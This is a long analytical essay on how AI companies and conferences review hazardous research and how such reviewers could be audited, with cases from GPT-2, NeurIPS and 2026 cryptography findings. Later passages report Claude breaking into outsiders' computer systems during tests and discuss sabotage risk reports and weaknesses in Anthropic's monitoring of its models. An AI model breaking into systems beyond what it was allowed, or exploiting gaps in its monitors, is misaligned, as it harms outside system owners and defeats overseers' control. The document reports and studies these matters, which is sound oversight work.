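Anthropic's staff have spoken unusually freely in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two current employees backed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that this came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion.

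These posts are some evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming statements even at an awkward time. But they aren't research papers, and an alarming statement about AI in general can improve a company's image by making its products sound powerful. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing. A harder test of Anthropic's reviewers would be a paper in which Anthropic's model did worse than a competitor's.

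### Why these staff belong in the room

Lawyers in a review can protect the public as well as the company. A dataset may contain people's phone numbers, or medical records that the researchers promised to keep private, and a computer scientist thinking about accuracy scores could easily miss them. A lawyer who refuses to publish the records until someone has removed the names prevents harm, even if the lawyer's main worry is a fine.

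Under responsible disclosure, researchers who find a security flaw tell the product's maker first and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Someone has to find the right person at the other company, agree on a date, and decide what to do if the date passes without a fix. Lawyers and communications staff are often better at this negotiation than the researchers. The agreed date also limits the delay, whereas the refusals described at DeepMind may have had no end date.

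Communications staff also know how outsiders will read a sentence. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or a sales pitch, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar estimates for years. A colleague who talks to journalists every day might have predicted that reaction and suggested a line of context. In a research paper, a careless summary can make a weak attack sound easy and attract people to try it, or frighten the public about one that works only in a laboratory. Adding an explanation usually fixes these problems without cutting any results.

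All this justifies consulting such staff, and sometimes waiting for them. It doesn't justify letting them veto an accurate finding that nobody could misuse.

### What leaks leave out

These cases reached the public because employees were angry enough to talk to a reporter, and employees have no such reason to report a review in which the public relations team had no comments. Reuters found at least three Google papers whose authors had been asked not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, in a year when the company's researchers worked on more than 1,000 projects. The true number was probably higher, since Reuters could count only the cases people showed it, but the article doesn't establish how much higher.

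Repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The several outlets that covered DeepMind's rules in April 2025 were all retelling one Financial Times investigation. Other outlets likewise retold WIRED's story about OpenAI and the Washington Post's about DeepMind's contracts. Most of the sources were researchers, who need publications for their careers and may attribute a refusal to concern for reputation when there was a better reason for it.

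The leaks support only half of the prediction drawn from the invented pair of papers. They include several accounts of companies blocking or softening criticism that could hardly have helped a criminal, but no clear case of communications staff approving a dangerous paper because it looked impressive. Scientists on the same panels may catch such papers, or the mistakes may never become public. An employee who noticed one would have good reason not to tell a reporter, because the story would lead more people to the dangerous method.

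## Public decisions about hazardous AI research: too much blocking or too little

Sometimes an organisation announces that it is withholding research as too dangerous. Outsiders then learn of the refusal without a leak and can argue about it while it is still in force. OpenAI made such an announcement about GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so in December 2026 about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography.

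### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Crootof describes how it turned two sentences about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so in February 2019 it published a version with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

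Some observers approved, but one group of critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others said it had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI". OpenAI exposed itself to both charges by saying what it was withholding. If it had published a paper on the small model and never mentioned the large one, few readers would have known that it had withheld anything.

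The announcement also led some others to restrict their releases. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and researchers in Seattle held back the largest version of GROVER, a similar text generator, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy withheld his copy of the full GPT-2 to help establish the same norm. But a staged release works only while everyone able to copy the model cooperates. Shevlane treats this dependence as central to the case in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained to reproduce GPT-2.

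OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the first announcement, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It reported a survey by researchers at Cornell University in which people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, and text from the next largest version, which had been public since August, at 6.72. By the autumn, withholding the full model probably offered very little protection. But OpenAI knew much less in February, and the absence of visible misuse by November is weak evidence that the original caution was wrong, because spammers have no reason to disclose which model they used.

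Announcing refusals could in principle correct a reviewer who is too strict. In the earlier model, people notice only one in a hundred of the timid reviewer's wrongful blocks. If announcements raised that to one in four, the expected blame for a wrongful block would rise from 0.1 to 2.5, and the threshold would rise to 4.8 per cent, the fair level. However, OpenAI's critics blamed the company without knowing whether the block was wrongful, and an organisation that expects blame for every refusal it announces can easily avoid it by refusing quietly.

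### Ethics review at conferences

Machine-learning conferences also make semi-public decisions about hazards. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact on society. Reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and specialist ethics reviewers then examined some of the flagged papers. That year the organisers rejected four of about 9,500 submissions on ethical grounds. Some of those four may not have been hazardous in the sense used here, since a conference can also object to data collected without consent.

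As with the biology journals, so few refusals could mean either that hazards are rare or that reviewers detect them poorly. The reviewers relied partly on what authors told them, and Shevlane identifies an incentive for authors to avoid controversial topics in their impact statements. Publishing at a major conference raises a researcher's status, and companies ask for such papers in job advertisements. An author who describes a serious misuse gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper and gains nothing in return. The authors who understand a hazard best therefore have a reason to write something bland, so reviewers flag fewer papers even though there are just as many hazards.

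Another difficulty in Shevlane's account is the gap between research and its applications. A paper that improves a general training method may describe no particular use. Criminals and doctors may both use the method later, after other people have built products on it, but a reviewer who has only the mathematics to read has little basis for estimating either use.

A conference's refusal also has less effect than it seems to, because authors often put their papers on a public preprint site around the time they submit them, and conferences generally tolerate this. Rejecting such a paper as dangerous denies its authors a publication and might discourage others from starting similar projects, but anyone who wants the method can still download it. A company's hazard reviewer decides before the work is released, and so has far more power both to prevent harm and to suppress something useful.

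### One attack published, another withheld

Anthropic made decisions in both directions in 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer verify who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that cut the effective key size in half. An attack on the smallest version, which exists only as a target for researchers, now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack.

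Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, consulted the US government and industry partners, and published the paper with working code on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because the simple fixes, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

This paper was easy to approve. No deployed system used HAWK, so publication endangered almost nobody, and it helped keep a weakened scheme from becoming a standard. Withholding it might not have achieved much. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that a person reached similar results later the same week. Two Leiden cryptographers had already come close to the attack, and one of them called the remaining step modest. But knowing that an attack existed may have helped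 the person who succeeded, so refusing publication could have delayed the discovery by more than a week.

Outsiders could also check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also welcomed the timing, because the world is now choosing new cryptographic algorithms and it is better to learn of their flaws before adopting them. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had more to lose than most, but he still counted it as a success that HAWK had led people to test a new idea seriously.

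In the July article, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects. On 30 November, it published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. By 5 December, the question had become practical. In a joint statement with OpenAI that day, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

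| Finding | Who depends on the target | What the companies made public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | Nobody yet | The method and working code |
| Lattice results, November | Organisations adopting some of the new standards, though the attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any in existence | Research papers |
| Weaknesses announced in December | Users of some of the cryptography in service today | Neither the algorithms, the methods nor the exact dates of discovery |

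The companies disclosed less where more people depended on the affected cryptography, as a fair reviewer would. Defenders also needed the details less in December than in July. HAWK's designers had to see the attack to learn that they couldn't easily repair the scheme, whereas the owner of a vulnerable website can move to the new standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak or why. The companies say that the new standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the flaw.

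But vagueness can cause harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a messy disclosure that led some people to speculate that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most widely used kinds, was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could have explained the findings stayed quiet, and calls panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. A company with money to replace only half of its systems this year would benefit from knowing which half to replace. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

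*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that other people decided the affair had been overblown. So the companies and the government faced complaints about both secrecy and alarmism in the same week, much as OpenAI had in 2019.

The timing of these complaints allows a rough comparison between silent and announced withholding. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer and kept it secret for months. The companies were withholding their findings in both October and December, but people began arguing over whether the companies should tell the public more only after they learned that the findings existed. The comparison isn't clean, because rumours had circulated beforehand and many critics objected more to the government's conduct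 than to the companies'. It still fits the claim that a refusal attracts blame mainly when somebody announces it.

### The reported request to pause

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, reportedly wanted to go further than withholding results. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this line of research after they told the NSA how quickly they were progressing, and it is unclear whether all of them paused. One fear was that China might steal the work. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down some of the companies' cryptography research and was proposing rules for the rest. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, then reported on 8 December that the agency disputed such accounts. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can stop work on one subject without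 slowing AI in general. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause but defended testing what their models could do.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, makes the best-known case against a pause. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to install defences, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so halting those attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She adds that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

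Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which gives her last point some support. But both have some of the strongest models in the world, so their success doesn't show how soon a weaker rival would find such weaknesses without stealing anything. If theft is the main danger, a pause reduces what there is to steal. It also leaves defenders unaware of flaws that already exist, and an adversary who found one independently would be the only one who knew about it. Whether a pause does more good than harm depends on how far behind the adversary is, which isn't clear from the public evidence.

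Most of the participants have a stake in the outcome. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI, who cited her approvingly, want to continue their research. The NSA's position is the most awkward, because a weakness in a foreign government's encryption is useful to it only until someone repairs it. The companies say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Any advice from the NSA would have come from people who know the hazard best but may have a reason to prefer silence. Soghoian argues that the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal such flaws already leans towards secrecy.

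VandeHei briefly reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without saying so. VandeHei could not establish why officials keep this quiet. Each of those decisions may have been right, but customers can't complain about a model they have never heard of, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason not to complain on their behalf. These decisions drew no debate, whereas critics could attack the GPT-2 decision for months.

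### When harm can be traced to a paper

The blame asymmetry depends on a harmful release being conspicuous, which is often doubtful in AI research. Someone who uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner is running a program that draws on dozens of papers. Even if the police find the program, they have little reason to ask which paper mattered most.

Investigators can trace harm to a single paper when the harmful material was released with it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images, pointed to over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The paper that introduced the dataset had won an award at NeurIPS the year before. LAION, the non-profit group that built the dataset, took it offline. The case shows how a wrongful release can come to light, although illegal material in a dataset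 isn't a typical information hazard. Thiel found the material by examining the dataset itself, without having to trace a crime back to its source. Public criticism fell on LAION, while anonymous peer review shielded the individuals who had recommended the paper.

Cryptography is at the other extreme. If a thief used a published attack to forge signatures, the mathematical method would almost certainly identify the paper, and everyone would know which company had released it. A reviewer who feared blame would therefore have withheld the December findings, but so would a fair one, because a break in encryption that millions of people rely on could do enormous harm. The December decision therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer acted from fear of blame or concern for the public.

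OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is some evidence against the simple blame model. The feared harms were diffuse, and hardly anyone could have traced a misleading article back to OpenAI. A company that cared only about blame would have released all of GPT-2 in February 2019 and been praised for it. OpenAI instead withheld the full version and put up with months of mockery. Either its staff really were worried about misuse or, as critics suspected, it valued the publicity more than it minded the mockery. The simple blame model leaves out both motives.

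Traceability also determines how reassuring a year without reported harm should be. Suppose a published method has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If investigators would trace the harm nine times in ten, a year without any report lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If they would trace it only one time in 20, the chance falls only to 19 per cent. A reviewer who approves papers whose harms are rarely traced will have a clean record whether or not the decisions are good, and after a few years managers may see no reason for anyone to read the papers closely.

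Reviewers may suffer little even when a harm is traced to their decision. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the people who decided what to withhold in December, and outsiders criticized the companies, the NSA and NIST. The members of the American biosecurity board that judged the bird-flu papers were more exposed to blame because their names were public. Inside a company, how much blame a reviewer gets depends on whether managers record who approved what and whether they look for someone to punish. The public cases provide little evidence about either.

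### How far the public cases can be judged

The strongest evidence of too much blocking comes from the last weeks of the GPT-2 release, when graduates had already made a rival model of the same size available and GPT-2's next largest version wrote almost as convincingly. Researchers lost little, since those who wanted a large text generator could use the graduates' model. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have published everything in February. Doing so would have brought mostly scientific benefits a few months sooner, while any harms would have been difficult to observe.

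The conference figures are also compatible with reviewers letting through a good deal of hazardous work, and LAION-5B shows that a paper can pass peer review and win a prize despite a serious problem. Neither is enough to estimate the rate of wrongful releases. That would require examining a sample of approved papers as closely as Thiel examined the dataset.

The December decision is too recent to assess, but it could become one of the few refusals that outsiders can check. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Once most other organisations have done the same, the main argument for hiding the methods will no longer apply. If the companies then publish the methods with the dates of discovery, cryptographers can judge how serious the weaknesses were and whether anyone else had found them in the meantime. Neither company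 has yet publicly committed to doing this.

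## How to audit hazard reviewers for both kinds of mistake

Outsiders may one day be able to check the December cryptography decision, but most refusals will never become public, so an organisation that wants to know how good its reviewers are has to collect the evidence itself. It usually has only the approval rate, which doesn't show whether reviewers approved the right papers. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 papers, two of which are hazardous. One reviewer refuses exactly those two. The other refuses two harmless papers and approves both hazardous ones. Both have an approval rate of 99 per cent, although the first made no mistakes and the second made four.

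Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 99 to 95 per cent, reviewers may have become timid, or authors may have submitted riskier work. To find out, someone has to reread individual papers or give reviewers test papers for which the auditor already knows the right decision.

### Reading the same paper twice

In a blinded re-review, a second panel judges a paper without knowing the first panel's decision. The NeurIPS conference has twice run a similar test of its reviewers, sending some submissions to two committees at once. The committees judged scientific merit rather than hazard, but the results show how much disagreement to expect.

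Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. Both committees finished reviewing 166 papers. They agreed to accept 22 and reject 101, and disagreed on the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of what the other accepted.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report repeating the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They told the papers' authors and asked them to keep it confidential, but did not tell the committees. The two committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, compared with the 35 per cent expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. As in the first experiment, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. It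 would have accepted only 15 per cent of the papers that the first committee rejected.

Many of these papers were borderline. The disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if we count the committees as agreeing whenever one had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. A hazard audit needs to find cases like these.

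The committees could also flag papers for ethics review, which is closer to hazard review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. If all 42 flagged papers deserved a flag, each committee missed nearly half of them. If only the three on both lists did, most of the flags were false alarms. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which case is closer to the truth.

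Two panels can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the length of their reference lists. Two panels of hazard reviewers could likewise agree because both are timid. The second panel should therefore face different incentives from the first. It could, for example, include outside experts whose careers don't depend on the same managers.

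The direction of disagreements can show whether one reviewer or panel is stricter than another. They were nearly balanced at NeurIPS, where in 2021 one committee alone accepted 107 papers and the other alone accepted 96. Suppose a hazard reviewer refuses 30 of 200 papers, and a second panel that re-reads all 200 would publish 12 of those 30 and refuse 3 of the 170 the reviewer approved. If both applied the same standard, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 4 times in 100. So the reviewer is probably stricter than the panel, though either standard could be the wrong one.

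Reading every paper twice takes a lot of time, and a small random sample finds almost no wrongful releases. If two of 200 papers are hazardous, a random sample of 20 has about a four in five chance of containing neither. The auditor would have to re-read 137 papers for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. It makes more sense to re-read the approved papers that the reviewer thought riskiest.

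Refusals are easier to audit because there are fewer of them. Suppose a panel re-reads 30 blocked papers and judges 12 publishable, or 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 59 per cent. The interval is wide, but even its lower end would mean the panel disagrees with nearly a quarter of the refusals. Some of the 12 will reflect ordinary inconsistency, since the second NeurIPS committee would have accepted 15 per cent of the rejected papers without any known difference in standards.

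To keep the panel blind, the auditor should mix refused and approved papers and have the panel read them before any of the approved ones are published. A panel member who has already seen a paper in print knows that someone approved it. Conferences that keep submissions confidential for months leave time for this. At NeurIPS, reviewing a tenth of the papers twice added about a tenth to the committees' workload.

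The organisation also has to decide in advance what happens when the panels disagree about an unpublished paper. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and so accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected. An organisation reviewing for hazards could not safely publish every paper that only one panel approved. But if either panel could block a paper, the audit would add another veto. A third reader who sees both panels' reasons could settle these cases.

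### Seeded cases

Airports test their screeners with software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who presses a button to report the image is told that it was a test. If the screener doesn't react, the software records a miss. Managers can then calculate a detection rate without sending anything dangerous through the airport.

The method tests only whether screeners recognise pictures. In 2015, according to news reports, undercover inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including hand searches, which projected images can't test. A hazard audit that used only short papers with obvious hazards would be similarly incomplete if reviewers tend to miss a single hazardous paragraph in a long appendix.

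An organisation could create a seeded case by disguising an obsolete method, such as an attack on a model that its maker has retired, or by changing a crucial step in a dangerous-looking method so that the method can't work. The test also needs harmless cases that sound alarming. Without them, a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. If the test has 20 of each kind, that reviewer will wrongly refuse all 20 harmless papers.

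A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses hazards. A reviewer who misses 14 per cent of hazards would still catch all the hazards in 20 hazardous cases about one time in 20. No misses in 20 cases therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the miss rate. With no misses in 60 cases, the bound falls to about 5 per cent.

Whether a 14 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on the harm. If one submission in 100 is hazardous, an approved paper has about a 0.14 per cent chance of being hazardous at that rate. This is low enough for ordinary hazards but too high when the harm would be a thousand times the benefit. Twenty cases can therefore be enough for ordinary hazards, but the gravest need 60.

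Known cases can also turn up by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude, the company's AI model, had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff then found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, while collecting material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic next ran a simple filter over 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. This scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but by the same calculation, finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent, and the staff who designed the new scan already knew what the four incidents looked like.

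Seeding hazardous cases can also change how reviewers judge real papers. Adding 20 hazardous cases to 200 real papers, two of which are hazardous, raises the share of hazards from 1 to 10 per cent. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers will then refuse papers on less evidence, so they will probably miss fewer real hazards and block more harmless work. The measured miss rate may hold only while the seeding continues.

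Reviewers may also spot the tests. Unlike an airport screener, a hazard reviewer has time to search for the method online or question the supposed author, so somebody has to play the author convincingly. Even a convincing set of test cases contains only hazards that the auditors could think of, so a good score doesn't show that the reviewer would recognise a new kind.

### Appeals and blocks that expire

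Appeals add little work, because a decision gets a second review only when an author asks for one. But authors choose which refusals to appeal, just as historians chose which American classification decisions to appeal, so we can't use the share of appeals that succeed to estimate how many refusals were wrong. Authors also don't appeal approvals, so a reviewer who dislikes losing appeals can avoid them by approving more papers.

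To balance this, an organisation could let any employee who thinks an approved paper is dangerous ask for a second look before publication. Employees will use that right only if they feel safe. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts. OpenAI denied retaliating and said an internal investigation had found violations involving sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may deter other employees from speaking up.

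An organisation can also make each refusal expire after, say, a year unless a reviewer renews it in writing. The reviewer then has to explain why the paper should stay secret, whereas an ordinary refusal stays in force if everyone does nothing. The American classification system works partly like this. Officials must set a date or event for declassifying a document, and most records of lasting historical value lose their classification after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption.

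If papers were published automatically when a refusal expired, a hazardous one could come out because a reviewer forgot the date, and nobody could take it back. Expiry should therefore lead to a new review by a different person. With ten refusals a year and no releases, the staff would have 50 files to renew annually by the end of the fifth year, and they would be tempted to sign without reading. Longer intervals after the first renewal would reduce the load but prolong any wrongful block not corrected at the first renewal.

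### Following a blocked result

An auditor can check each year whether anyone else has published what the organisation refused. Cortes and Lawrence did something similar with papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They traced 680 of these by searching for later papers with similar titles by the same lead author. Among the 680, papers with higher review scores were later cited more, but among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant relation to citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones, which they could not have learned from the accepted papers alone.

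Searching by title won't work for most blocked hazards, because the later paper will have different authors who use different words. Someone who understands the method has to do the search, preferably on the organisation's own computers, since typing the details into an outside service could leak them.

Suppose reviewers refuse 30 papers, and within two years of each refusal other groups have published ten of the results, after an average of nine months. Fewer than half the results have appeared, so the median delay for all 30 is more than two years, not nine months.

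Refusing a paper may allow enough time to repair a flaw, even if the same findings are published elsewhere nine months later. But that publication can make the refusal look pointless, which encourages reviewers to approve more. Reviewers should therefore record the purpose of the delay when they refuse a paper, so that the auditor can check whether anyone used the time for that purpose.

### Scoring written estimates

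If reviewers write down probabilities, an auditor can score the estimates once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a 70 per cent chance that another group will publish within a year scores 0.09 if one does and 0.49 if none does. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

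The score is almost useless for judging estimates of the probability of serious harm. Suppose one paper in 100 causes serious harm and the auditor somehow finds out about every case. A reviewer who always answers zero gets an average score of 0.0100, while one who always answers 1 per cent gets 0.0099. In practice, nobody could tell them apart, although the first has declared every paper safe. Reviewers should therefore also estimate things that happen fairly often and that someone can check, such as whether a vendor will repair a flaw by a given date or whether a competent engineer can make the method work within a week.

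Even then, the auditor needs many estimates. If a reviewer estimates a 70 per cent chance of an event on 40 occasions and it happens on 28 of them, the estimates match the outcomes exactly, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 53 to 83 per cent.

A reviewer could also predict whether the second panel will refuse the paper. These predictions are easy to score for both approved and refused papers. But a reviewer who wants a good score will learn to imitate the panel, even when it is too timid.

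Written estimates also protect reviewers from being judged in hindsight. If a reviewer put the risk at 2 per cent and explained why, a manager will find it harder to claim after an accident that the danger was obvious. Company lawyers may object to written estimates, however, because someone harmed by a published method could cite that figure in court.

### Separating the reasons for a refusal

Reviewers can state on a review form whether they are refusing a paper because of hazard, reputation or competition. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) shows that outsiders can check such labels. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that one of the company's models would act against its users or developers. METR read the full report and examined all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the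 stated reasons were right, whether the company's interests justified the loss to the public, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed four passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety passage also concerned the company's own security. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public much, but that the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

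This is close to an audit of wrongful blocks. METR examined every removed passage, so the result has no sampling error. But Anthropic also privately told METR things that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether they should have. An audit of hazard reviewers would have the same gap if it covered refused papers but not projects that authors never wrote up.

The labels work less well when one fact fits two of them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast could call that information a hazard, but Anthropic would also lose money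 if its rivals caught up.

A form could deal with this by asking whether the reviewer would still refuse the paper if no competitor could read it, and whether they would still refuse it if no journalist could. A dishonest reviewer can lie, but an honest one who has confused these concerns with hazard may notice. Over a year, the answers would also show how many papers the organisation had blocked for hazard alone.

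### Who can audit the reviewers

An organisation's own staff can see everything, but they work for the managers who may want a paper stopped. Outsiders are freer of that pressure, but they need the organisation's permission for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.

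Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

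Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removed confidential details and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts. According to one of Reuters' sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

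The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen one laboratory's training methods could hardly forget them when evaluating the next. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the same information can be both valuable property and evidence of risk. A right to approve the whole report would be especially awkward in an audit of hazard reviewers, because the people who check it for sensitive material might be the reviewers it criticises.

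METR's work shows that an evaluator can say something useful without revealing the details. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to a security researcher's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic withheld such weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

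That is a sensible reason to withhold the details, because a model that had learned what its monitors miss might exploit it. But the weaknesses were also embarrassing, and people who read only the public version would have thought too well of the monitoring. METR told the public that the missing material made the monitoring look worse, but kept the examples secret. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review and did neither, although METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments. An auditor of hazard reviewers could likewise report that half of the refusals looked unnecessary without describing any of the papers.

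The terms have since changed. Under the agreement for its November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with the company on one point, saying that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. These rights let readers see that something is missing, but not check METR's reasoning. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

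Auditors also fear blame, because an auditor who releases a blocked paper that later helps a criminal would be blamed just as the original reviewer would have been. The auditor's verdict should therefore count towards a total and not release a paper by itself. Auditors with nothing at stake may become careless, so the organisation should include some seeded cases in their pile as well.

They also have to read the hazardous material, and each additional reader could leak it. Anthropic has dealt with this by having auditors work inside the company. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. An audit of the most dangerous papers could use two or three such readers and keep every copy on the organisation's machines.

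### Which way each method pushes

Reviewers will adjust their decisions if they know how the auditor will judge them, and several of these methods check for only one kind of mistake.

| Method | Mistakes it can reveal | Likely pressure on reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting harmful releases | Wrongful releases | Refuse more |
| Hazardous seeded cases | Wrongful releases | Refuse more |
| Harmless seeded cases | Wrongful blocks | Approve more |
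| Appeals by authors | Wrongful blocks | Approve more |
| Blocks that expire | Wrongful blocks | Approve more |
| Tracking later publication | Some wrongful blocks | Approve more |
| Blinded re-review of approvals and refusals | Both | Move towards the panel's standard |
| Scored estimates | Neither directly | Estimate more carefully |
| Separate reasons | Refusals on grounds other than hazard | Stop citing hazard as a pretext |

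An audit method that catches only one kind of mistake is useful for correcting a reviewer who tends to make that kind. The timid reviewer in the earlier model expects almost no blame for a wrongful block. If re-review exposed a quarter of those blocks, this reviewer would apply the fair threshold. Using only hazardous seeded cases would make the same reviewer even stricter.

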